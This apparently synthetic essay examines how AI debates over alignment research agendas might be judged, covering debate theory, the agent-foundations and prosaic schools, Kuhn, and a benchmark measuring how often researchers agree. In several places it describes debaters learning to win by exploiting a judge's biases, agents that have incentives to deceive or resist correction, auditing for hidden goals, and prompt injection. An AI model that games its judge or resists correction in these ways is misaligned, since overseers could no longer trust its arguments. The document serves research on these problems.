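# Judging AI debates over alignment agendas when alignment researchers disagree about what a solution is

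## What an AI debate over alignment agendas is, and what its judge decides

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Alignment researchers pursue many agendas. An agenda is a research programme with a view of what the alignment problem is, a method, and a claim about how the method would help solve it. Some researchers now plan to hand much of this work to AI systems, but someone would still have to decide which agendas deserve the effort.

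AI debate is one method that could help with that decision. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. In an agenda debate, the question is which alignment agenda is better, or whether a given one deserves support. The judge can be a person, a group or another AI model. The verdict also serves as the debaters' reward in training, so the judge's standards shape how the debaters argue.

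No published experiment appears to have had alignment researchers from rival camps judge AI debates over alignment agendas. The evidence on how such debates would go comes from theory, debates on other subjects, and alignment researchers' writing about automating their own field.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit of human feedback. People can train an AI system by rating what it does, but only while they can tell good behaviour from bad. For harder tasks they proposed a game between two AI systems with a human judge. The simplest version goes as follows:

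1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses (the game is zero-sum), and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a separate model that predicts human verdicts to judge most training debates.

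In their worked example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice, who goes first, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of either place. Strong debaters should steer towards the point that decides the answer, so the judge can rely on a short exchange instead of a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read.

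Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replaced the human with a judge that can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks, and proved that with perfect debaters such a judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which covers anything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. In one of their examples, Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them are in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After enough rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

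The argument depends on that last step, and an agenda debate has no obvious counterpart to the single number. A dispute between two agendas may well come down to a claim such as "experiments on today's models are weak evidence about much stronger ones", which the judge can't check by looking something up.

With human judges, the proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises work from 2020 in which Barnes and Christiano found a problem with the claim. A debater on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument that their opponent had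 no short way to rebut.

Experimenters usually test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides without an opponent's reply. A researcher who pitches a proposal to a funder with no rival present is in much the same position as that AI. People can take the place of the AI debaters in such tests. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they argued in free text about a story, quoted evidence from it and took questions from the judge.

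### What the reward measures

Write J for the judge's choice, 0 or 1, after reading the question q, the answers a and the statements s. The reward of debater i is then

r_i = +1 if J(q, a, s) = i, and −1 otherwise,

so that r_0 + r_1 = 0. The expected reward is

E[r_i] = 2·P(J = i) − 1.

This expression has no term for the truth. A change to the debater raises its reward exactly when the change makes this judge more likely to pick that debater.

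When does that amount to a reward for being right? Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is correct, that debater i holds it with probability p, and that the judge errs with probability ε whatever the debaters say. Then

P(J = i) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

When the judge's random error rate ε is 0, a debater's probability of persuading the judge equals their probability of being right. When ε is 0.2, a debater who is right nine times in ten wins 74% of debates, and one who is right half the time wins 50%. Random error weakens the incentive to be right but doesn't reverse it as long as ε is below one half, and the error averages out over many debates.

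When the judge's errors depend on what the debaters say, a debater can raise ε. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows this. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels and made it the judge. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters picked them. Debate reduced the judge's errors, but where the judge still erred, the dishonest debater had found a weak spot. Errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, while the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a quirk of the rules, under which the honest debater could not point to a black spot where an 8 would be white.

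Suppose, as an extreme case, that a judge prefers agenda X to agenda Y with probability 0.8 whatever the debaters argue. A debater who proposes X against an opponent who proposes Y then expects a reward of 0.6, whichever agenda is better. Both debaters can choose their answers, so training would lead both to propose X. Irving and colleagues also note that after training, the system can give its answer without a debate. Its users would then receive the judge's original opinion from a system that appears to have weighed the two agendas.

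Real judges are presumably less stubborn than this. Irving and colleagues raised a milder version of the problem, belief bias, which is the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. They asked whether Bob could ever win if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, and left the question to experiment.

### Why anyone would debate agendas

The main argument for automating alignment research is that time may be short. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that making superintelligence safe may take a lot of difficult work in a short period, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. OpenAI had already planned to automate this research. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described the plan as training a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then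 asking it to work out how to align superintelligence.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how the choice of research direction might shift from people to AI agents. Early on, people set the targets and the agents run experiments. Later, the agents propose directions, and even new paradigms and metrics, while people evaluate the output and divide the resources, much as a funding body does. The paper lists steering a body of research as one of the important tasks in such a programme, which involves judging whether individual directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

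They class steering as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even without being able to specify how. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time, because a mistaken finding that a system is safe could lead to its release. *Automating alignment may be harder than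 automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

Automated researchers already do well on crisp tasks, where success is easy to measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But the best method gave no statistically significant gain on a production model.

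Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, addressed ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on small models, trying to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues note that this comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

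In the study, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This doesn't show that the choice of agenda is unimportant, because a direction there meant a way to raise a fixed score, and people had already picked the ten failures and the benchmarks. Agendas differ on questions such as whether those benchmarks track what will matter in far more capable systems, and no score in the experiment bears on that. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist.

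*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated research loop for four-legged robot navigation, and argues that judgements of research direction are "not derivable from the metric being optimised". The loop sends every such decision to an oracle that applies one researcher's taste. That seems sensible for a single project with one owner, but in alignment, where researchers disagree about what a solution is, choosing the researcher would already settle much of the question.

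Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. Some work has a number that should go up, and in ordinary empirical science people can run another experiment. In what he calls conceptual research, people think, argue and come to a view, with no later result to check it against. Much of the choice between alignment agendas is like this. Debate looks attractive here because people have to rely mainly on argument anyway, so they might as well hear strong arguers on both sides. Carlsmith is cautious about how much debate can help. He suggests that a large team of crowd workers would be badly placed to evaluate new work in string theory even if they could listen to AIs debate it. He thinks the task is substantially easier when the research is only at the level of top human experts, though he also asks, top experts "according to who?"

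### Judges who do not share a standard

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used the term "paradigm" for the shared problems, exemplary results and standards by which a scientific community judges work. A field is pre-paradigmatic until it has such shared standards. Two referees within a paradigm can disagree about how well a proposal meets the standards, but they both accept those standards. Alignment research looks pre-paradigmatic. Carlsmith reports meeting some people who think only conceptual alignment research counts for much, and others who see almost no use in it.

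The field's two main schools are agent foundations and prosaic alignment. Researchers in agent foundations want a mathematical and conceptual theory of agency, goals and reasoning before they trust any method for aligning powerful AI. They tend to doubt that success with current models is much evidence about far stronger ones. Researchers in prosaic alignment work on AI built with current machine-learning methods, mostly by experimenting on existing models. They tend to expect their findings to carry over, at least enough to help with the next systems.

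People have been having something like an agenda debate for years. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of agent foundations, that the effective altruism movement has spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal. Yudkowsky says people cannot work out who is right even though both men are honest. This is an anecdote from an interested party about a dispute that had no controlled rules, but it fits poorly with a theory in which the difficulty lies in catching a liar.

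It also changes what ε in the earlier formula could mean. Polling more judges from one school averages out their random errors, but not the effect of a standard they all share. That effect may not be error at all, because calling a verdict wrong requires a standard, and the schools disagree about which standard to use. Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing oversight protocols assume a single human who can judge each piece of the question clearly and correctly.

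Whoever sets up an agenda debate therefore has to decide whose judgment the debaters should learn to satisfy. Readers of the verdict also need to know the judge's prior, the probability the judge gave to the claim before hearing the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this point about questions with a correct answer, where a judge's accuracy after a debate may only reflect what the judge knew beforehand. Agendas have no agreed answer to score against, so it is harder to rule out that the verdict only repeats the views of the judge's school.

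## What each school of alignment research counts as a solution

Before a debate over alignment agendas starts, its organizers need each school's standards for a solution in writing. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether the verdict merely restates those standards.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". Few researchers in either school would reject that general aim, but the two schools disagree about what would show that someone had achieved it.

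### Agent foundations

The school's name goes back to a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the report. MIRI retitled it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, according to a later note on the same page. MIRI meant to spend about half its time on the second agenda, according to its *New paper* (2016), so a school is better identified by its standards than by where its members work.

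In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide the alignment problem into three parts: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying goals that are actually beneficial, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They expect trouble with all three. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a highly capable agent would by default have a reason to take resources people are using and to deceive or resist anyone who might change it.

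Soares and Fallenstein don't consider extensive testing enough, even when combined with a gut feeling that the system will keep working elsewhere. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect far more capable systems to find shortcuts that nobody has imagined, with much worse consequences.

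Soares and Fallenstein want researchers to understand precisely what problem an AI system has to solve and why that system will solve it. They draw an analogy to chess, where no computer can search every possible game, so programs rely on heuristics, but a researcher who lacks the concept of a game tree can't justify confidence in any heuristic. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked that concept, argued in 1836 that a mechanism could not play chess. Claude Shannon described an idealised solution to chess in 1950, and Soares and Fallenstein want to give general intelligence the same kind of foundation.

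For this school, a finished solution is a design together with an explanation of why the system would keep pursuing its intended goal in situations its programmers didn't foresee. Even small parts of this have proved difficult. One toy problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein knew of only a partial solution.

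They also picked problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to AI. In their view, nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to manipulate its programmers, though early systems could do some of the work if people could trust the results enough. A judge who agrees has a reason to discount an agenda debate between very capable debaters, however good the arguments sound.

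In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares applied this outlook to about a dozen plans. He expects what he calls a sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities start to generalise far beyond its training and its alignment fails to keep up. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people went on to invent birth control. He judges a plan by whether its success would help anyone direct an AI after that point. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions explores the hypothesis that concepts have a common form which people could use to read an AI's thinking. It passes Soares's test, although Soares does not expect it to succeed. Most research by newcomers fails the test, because he thinks it could achieve its stated goals without addressing the hard part.

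### Prosaic alignment

Christiano's case for this school starts from the possibility that developers will reach and then surpass human-level AI by extending existing methods, without new insight into how intelligence works. If so, researchers already know roughly what they will have to align and can start now. "Prosaic" describes the methods, but the systems the school worries about include ones far more capable than people.

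Christiano set out his differences with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 list, which he says he states mostly without argument. They also agree on substantial points. Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people drift towards whatever is tractable. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience won't force anyone to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

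But Christiano disagrees about what experiments can teach. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He thinks they can even study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its programmers. He sees nothing in foreseeable training methods that would require alignment to survive a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable.

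This school defines a finished solution less precisely. Christiano doubts that anyone could write down a reward function that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the AI. A solution of this kind is a procedure that people repeat at each level of capability, checking the result each time. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* includes a comparable condition, that people gain the ability to elicit a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents. People could have that ability without the formal explanation that Soares and Fallenstein ask for.

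Soares says plans that rely on gradual training assume away the hard problem. Christiano says Yudkowsky attacks particular versions of a proposal, such as one way of using interpretability tools, when future researchers will be free to choose better ones. A more recent critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, goes further. It says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case, offers "vague theoretical arguments", parables and a long piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence.

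### The same agenda before two judges

Suppose a team proposes to train current language models to be honest, including about their own plans. To measure the result, the team would question the models in situations left out of training, where it knows the true answers, and count the false statements. Suppose also that the method works and the count falls sharply.

A judge from agent foundations would probably call the truthful AI agenda harmless and perhaps useful, but beside the point. Soares comes close to this verdict in an imaginary conversation with a supporter of the agenda. (He warns that his invented characters may misrepresent the real people.) He agrees that truthfulness would be a fine property for a powerful AI, but asks how anyone would instill it and preserve it after the sharp left turn. The agenda would need to explain why truthfulness survives better than other desirable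 properties. He thinks researchers don't know how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is harder to specify than diamond because it involves the operators' state of mind and the line between explaining and manipulating.

A judge from the prosaic school would be more likely to support the agenda, with conditions about how the method was tested. Christiano's list does not assess this proposal, but the reasons can be inferred from it. If capabilities grow gradually, researchers can use a method that works on this year's models as a starting point for next year's, and learn what to fix from where it fails. More honest models would also be more useful assistants in alignment research. But a judge who shares Christiano's worry about tractable but irrelevant work would ask whether any of the tested models had a motive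 to lie and could recognise a test.

A simple formula shows how far apart two careful judges can end up. Let t be the probability that honesty training works in much stronger AI roughly as it does in current models. Let a be the probability that the stronger AI is honest if it does, and b the probability if it doesn't. The probability that the stronger AI is honest is then

P = t·a + (1 − t)·b.

Better experiments on current models mainly raise a. If they raise it from 0.6 to 0.9 and don't change t or b, P rises by 0.3t, which is 21 percentage points for a judge with t = 0.7 and 1.5 for a judge with t = 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show that a debate about the quality of the experiments could rightly change one judge's P a lot and the other's very little, because the two judges disagree about t.

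### Four kinds of disagreement

Part of the disagreement about t concerns facts about future AI, such as whether capabilities will rise smoothly or in jumps, and whether AI will become a great help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. These questions have answers, though the answers may come too late to be useful. Some of the questions concern governments more than AI itself. A contributor to the 2026 discussion *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* suggests that prosaic methods could play a large role if a treaty froze AI development and allowed each further step only when people were "sure" that the next model was aligned. They concede that proving this may amount to solving alignment. On this view, the value of prosaic work depends heavily on whether such a treaty exists, and someone who assessed only the research would miss this.

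Two judges who agree about the facts may still have different **standards of evidence**. Suppose that relying on a method brings a benefit B if it works and a loss L if it fails. Relying on it is then worthwhile, on average, when the probability p that it works satisfies pB > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (L + B).

If a failure would do as much harm as a success would do good, a judge can accept a method that is just over 50% likely to work. If the harm would be 99 times the good, the probability must be above 99%. Two judges who both give a method a 90% chance of working can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how bad a failure would be. Soares and Fallenstein cite the size of the stakes as their reason for wanting more than tests. However, relying on a method requires a much higher probability than funding research on it, and a badly worded debate question could confuse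 the two thresholds.

Judges can also weigh agreed criteria differently. Both schools care whether an agenda bears on the real difficulty and whether anyone can make progress on it. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they were tractable, and Christiano complains about researchers who choose problems on the basis of tractability. Yet Soares would rather see people attempt the central problem with little chance of success than succeed at something peripheral. He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent agendas, each of which would solve the problem if it worked. For him, whether an agenda deserves support depends partly on what everyone else is working on, which a debate between two agendas leaves out.

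Finally, the schools disagree about the definition of the problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that aiming a powerful AI at anything at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. Two people could accept every number the team reports and still disagree about whether the honesty agenda is alignment research. Someone who defines alignment as solving the aiming problem might say it isn't, while someone who defines it as getting AI systems to do what their users intend would see reducing lies in current models as a direct contribution.

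The four kinds overlap in practice. A judge who says "this experiment tells us nothing" may mean that the future will be discontinuous, that the stakes are high enough to require a proof, that another line of work matters more, or that the experiment is about something else. The verdict alone doesn't show which, so judges would have to give their reasons too.

### How far Kuhn's account applies

Kuhn's essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) deals mainly with people who share their criteria and still choose differently. He lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five but disagree about how to apply one, or about which matters more when they conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and it clashed with accepted physics, but it explained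 the broad motions of the planets with less mathematical apparatus. Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which influence a choice without dictating it. He thought the resulting variety of choices was useful, because a new theory needs supporters before it has proved itself.

This describes the disagreement over weights well. It also implies that a written rubric listing relevance, tractability and rigour would not make an agent-foundations judge and a prosaic-alignment judge agree, even if both followed it faithfully.

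Kuhn's better-known claim is that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure, because their supporters disagree about which problems a theory must solve and use the same words in different senses. Some of this happens in alignment research. Soares's essay includes an exchange about Stuart Armstrong's project to make image classifiers ask for guidance when a case is ambiguous, as a first step towards aligning much stronger systems. Rob Bensinger, who works with Soares, objects to calling such classifiers aligned. He uses "alignment" for the problem posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He compares the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

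But the people in that exchange understand one another well enough. Rebecca Gorman, who works with Armstrong, agrees that aligning AGI is more than a scaled-up version of making classifiers robust, and explains why she would still start with the smaller problem. Christiano can say which of Yudkowsky's claims he accepts and which he rejects. The schools seem only partly incommensurable, and a judge could learn the other side's vocabulary.

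The greater obstacle is a lack of results that both sides would accept. Kuhn thought that scientists who only partly understood each other could still show each other what their theories achieved. Everyone in alignment would be impressed by an AI that remained honest while being far more capable than people, but nobody has built one.

### Ngo and Marks on measuring progress

Some of this would matter less if researchers could agree on a measure of progress. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes one for alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and other unwanted traits in a model. Researchers would build model organisms (models with a deliberately planted flaw) and have AI agents investigate them. Auditing researchers would then try to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of these tests.

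Marks envies fields such as architecture design, where researchers know which number they are trying to improve and broadly agree that improving it is progress. In alignment, he says, newcomers don't know what to work on and nobody can tell which research bets are succeeding. A small group of thought leaders effectively guides the field.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. Drawing on Kuhn, he argues that the greatest advances bring new concepts that can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve, and Ngo doubts that anyone could have done so for Darwin's theory of evolution or for special relativity. A field that had fixed its metrics just after Galileo would have missed most of later physics. Ngo regards the troubles Marks lists as signs of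 health. He thinks junior researchers ought to feel unsure in a confusing field, and should learn to judge research for themselves instead of optimising a proxy someone else designed. He believes bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

Marks agrees with Ngo about bad metrics, but says he was proposing one particular measure after long work on auditing, and that Ngo should explain what is wrong with it. He also points out that Ngo's argument from Kuhn would count against every attempt to steer research with concrete problems, with or without numbers. He thinks a good way to show that an insight is real is to use it to solve a problem nobody else can solve, and gives the example of physicists building the atomic bomb.

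Marks has the stronger logical position, since a general argument about scientific revolutions can't show that a specific test is misleading. Two other commenters raised more specific doubts. Fabien Roger expects a typical method to succeed against a given model organism either nearly always or almost never. If so, small gains in an average score mean little, and most of the value lies in building good test cases. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern is that the test models will differ too much from the AI systems that worry him most. Simply probing behaviour works very well on current models because they are bad at concealing secret aims, but he doesn't expect it to work on those systems. Marks confirms that good test models take a lot of work to build. He estimates that one of them took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he guesses he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

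The two sides of this dispute don't correspond to the two schools. In his essay, Soares attributes Ngo's technical intuitions to an imaginary optimist who thinks a little cleverness in training might be enough, yet in 2025 Ngo defended theory against metrics. Assigning judges to schools by their general optimism could therefore misjudge their views on evidence. Work by Chen and colleagues on ten measured failures has since shown that automated researchers can raise scores of this sort, but that doesn't answer Ngo's objection, which is about who picks the score.

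### Whether "pre-paradigmatic" is a fair label

The four troubles on Marks's list are roughly what Kuhn's account would predict for a field without a paradigm, and Marks himself says they go along with being pre-paradigmatic. Some alignment researchers distrust the word "pre-paradigmatic" because they say it protects theories from testing, since any failure to make predictions is taken as a sign of the field's youth. They also say that many of the standard ideas make no predictions that can be checked before takeoff, a period of very rapid growth in AI capabilities.

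Soares's essay gives this complaint some support. Some people had told him they would change their minds if language models were strangely bad at ethical questions. He replies that his view doesn't predict this, or much more advance evidence than there already is. He may well be right, since a danger that appears only in very capable systems would leave few traces in weak ones. But this means that the good behaviour of current models can't refute his position, and their bad behaviour can't do much to confirm it. A judge has to assess it almost entirely by argument, which is where a skilled debater has the most influence.

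The label also fits some parts of the field better than others. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, Dung looks only at empirical work on actual systems, not formal or conceptual research. He finds that researchers there study a distinctive set of techniques, make general causal claims about them and build on one another's results. So prosaic alignment may have something like its own paradigm, even though the field as a whole lacks one. If so, close agreement about an agenda among a panel of prosaic researchers would not show that alignment researchers in general would agree.

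Dung's main claim is that empirical alignment research is unusually value-laden, in that ethical and political values affect its results as well as its choice of topics. One reason, which he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that how much evidence a researcher should demand depends on how bad an error would be. The other is that the field makes what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims about something that people can define only by making a value judgement. "This method makes models more harmless" is an example, since people disagree about what counts as harm.

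Dung disputes a possible defence of researchers, that they only make claims of the form "given this definition of harmless, the method works" and leave the choice of definition to others. He says they rarely write this way. None of the abstracts he cites as examples identifies any of its assumptions as ethical or normative. He chose those examples himself and says that confirming the pattern would take a full literature review.

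The honesty agenda has the same feature. Before the team can count a model's false statements, it has to decide whether a misleading omission is one of them, and a judge who accepts the team's figures also accepts that decision. Soares lists what an AI can "honestly" leave out among the questions that make truth so hard to specify.

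## How often alignment researchers agree when they rate the same proposals and arguments

The two schools' standards suggest that their members would often judge an agenda differently. Anyone choosing judges also needs to know how much researchers within one school disagree, because a verdict is of little use if it depends on which member judges. Two datasets give some idea of this. In one, researchers rated short research proposals, and in the other they rated arguments, many of them philosophical. They judged the texts directly, without hearing AI debaters, and neither dataset compares the two schools.

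### Rating research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether AI models can pick out the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers prefer. They first had to find out which proposals the researchers preferred and whether the researchers agreed with each other.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have motivated it. One question is about prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI system reads, such as a web page, tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. The questioner says that defences keep scoring well on benchmarks but new kinds of attack get through once the system is in use, and asks what research would help. The team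 kept 45 of the questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate proposals for each. AI graders, with some human feedback, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then rated the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each submitted revised scores.

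Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the question with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben form one pair on the prompt-injection question, and Chloe and Dan form the other. Ana prefers the first proposal, rating it 4 and the second 2. Chloe also prefers the first, rating them 3 and 2, but Dan prefers the second, rating them 2 and 3. Ana's agreement with the other pair on this comparison is therefore 50%. If Dan had given both proposals a 3, his tie would not have counted.

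The results for proposals that answered the same question were as follows:

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't change that. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after a discussion.

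The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way if they were independent. The true margin is probably wider because the same people and proposals recur. The drop from 53% to 49% is well within the noise, so the data don't show that discussion did any harm. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 untied comparisons, and that person's agreement with the others rose only from 59% to 62%.

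After the discussions, agreement rose among the confident judgments and fell among the rest. If the discussions had improved the researchers' judgment in general, the bottom row of the table should have risen too, but it didn't. Talking to a colleague may have helped researchers learn which of their opinions would hold up, without making their opinions much better on average. The conversation does seem to have done more than average out errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's, agreement was 57%, though this comes from only 44 comparisons.

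To get labels for testing models, Baig and colleagues kept only confident, post-discussion judgments in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also compared proposals across questions, which gave many more pairs, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the labels.

Baig and colleagues calculated that estimate by drawing one outside score for each proposal and comparing the two, because for many of the pairs no single outside researcher had rated both proposals. Their post on the benchmark also gives a more usual measure, which uses only the pairs where another researcher had scored both. Agreement on that measure is 83%, but it covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. Baig and colleagues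 also collected ratings on 24 further questions from four of the ten researchers, but left them out partly because agreement was much lower.

### Correcting for chance

An agreement rate of 77% sounds high, but two people who answered at random would agree half the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the raters cover:

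κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With ties removed, each comparison has two possible outcomes, and it is arbitrary which proposal counts as the first, so it is reasonable to set chance agreement at one half. This gives κ = 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement. κ is then 0.06 for all judgments before discussion (53% agreement), 0.36 for confident judgments after discussion (68%), and 0.54 for the final pairs (77%). Without the four most frequent proposals, κ for the final pairs is about 0.40.

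This has the same form as a debater's expected reward, which is 2P − 1 when the debater wins with probability P. Suppose a debater learned to predict one of these researchers perfectly and always backed the proposal that researcher preferred. If a second researcher from the same group judged the debates and ignored the arguments, the debater's average reward would be about 0.06, out of a maximum of 1. Restricting the debates to pairs like the final 92 would raise it to 0.54. A debater trained on one judge could therefore learn a lot that is specific to that judge, even when all the available judges work on similar problems.

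### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and looked for the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. About 37% came from problems that more time or better writing might have fixed: one researcher had misread the proposal (17%), one didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%), both found the text confusing (6%), or it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question (5%). Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and the remaining 19% had other causes. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarised the transcripts, drew up these categories and sorted the disagreements into them, so the percentages are approximate.

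In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about the simplest proposal, which was to check directly whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. She defended it as a necessary first step. He thought it merely carried out what the question asked and preferred a more novel idea. Although neither had misunderstood anything, they still ranked the two proposals differently. She moved to scoring them equally but put her choice nominally first, and he kept his slightly ahead.

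The schools disagree about facts, standards of evidence, weights and the definition of the problem. The list includes facts, as "empirical expectations", and weights, which together account for 44% of the disagreements. It has no category for standards of evidence or the definition of the problem. Some of those disagreements may be in the "other" group, but a simpler explanation is that the instructions had largely settled both. Baig and colleagues asked the raters to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for Anthropic's fellows, and told anyone unfamiliar with that kind of research to skim Anthropic's alignment blog first.

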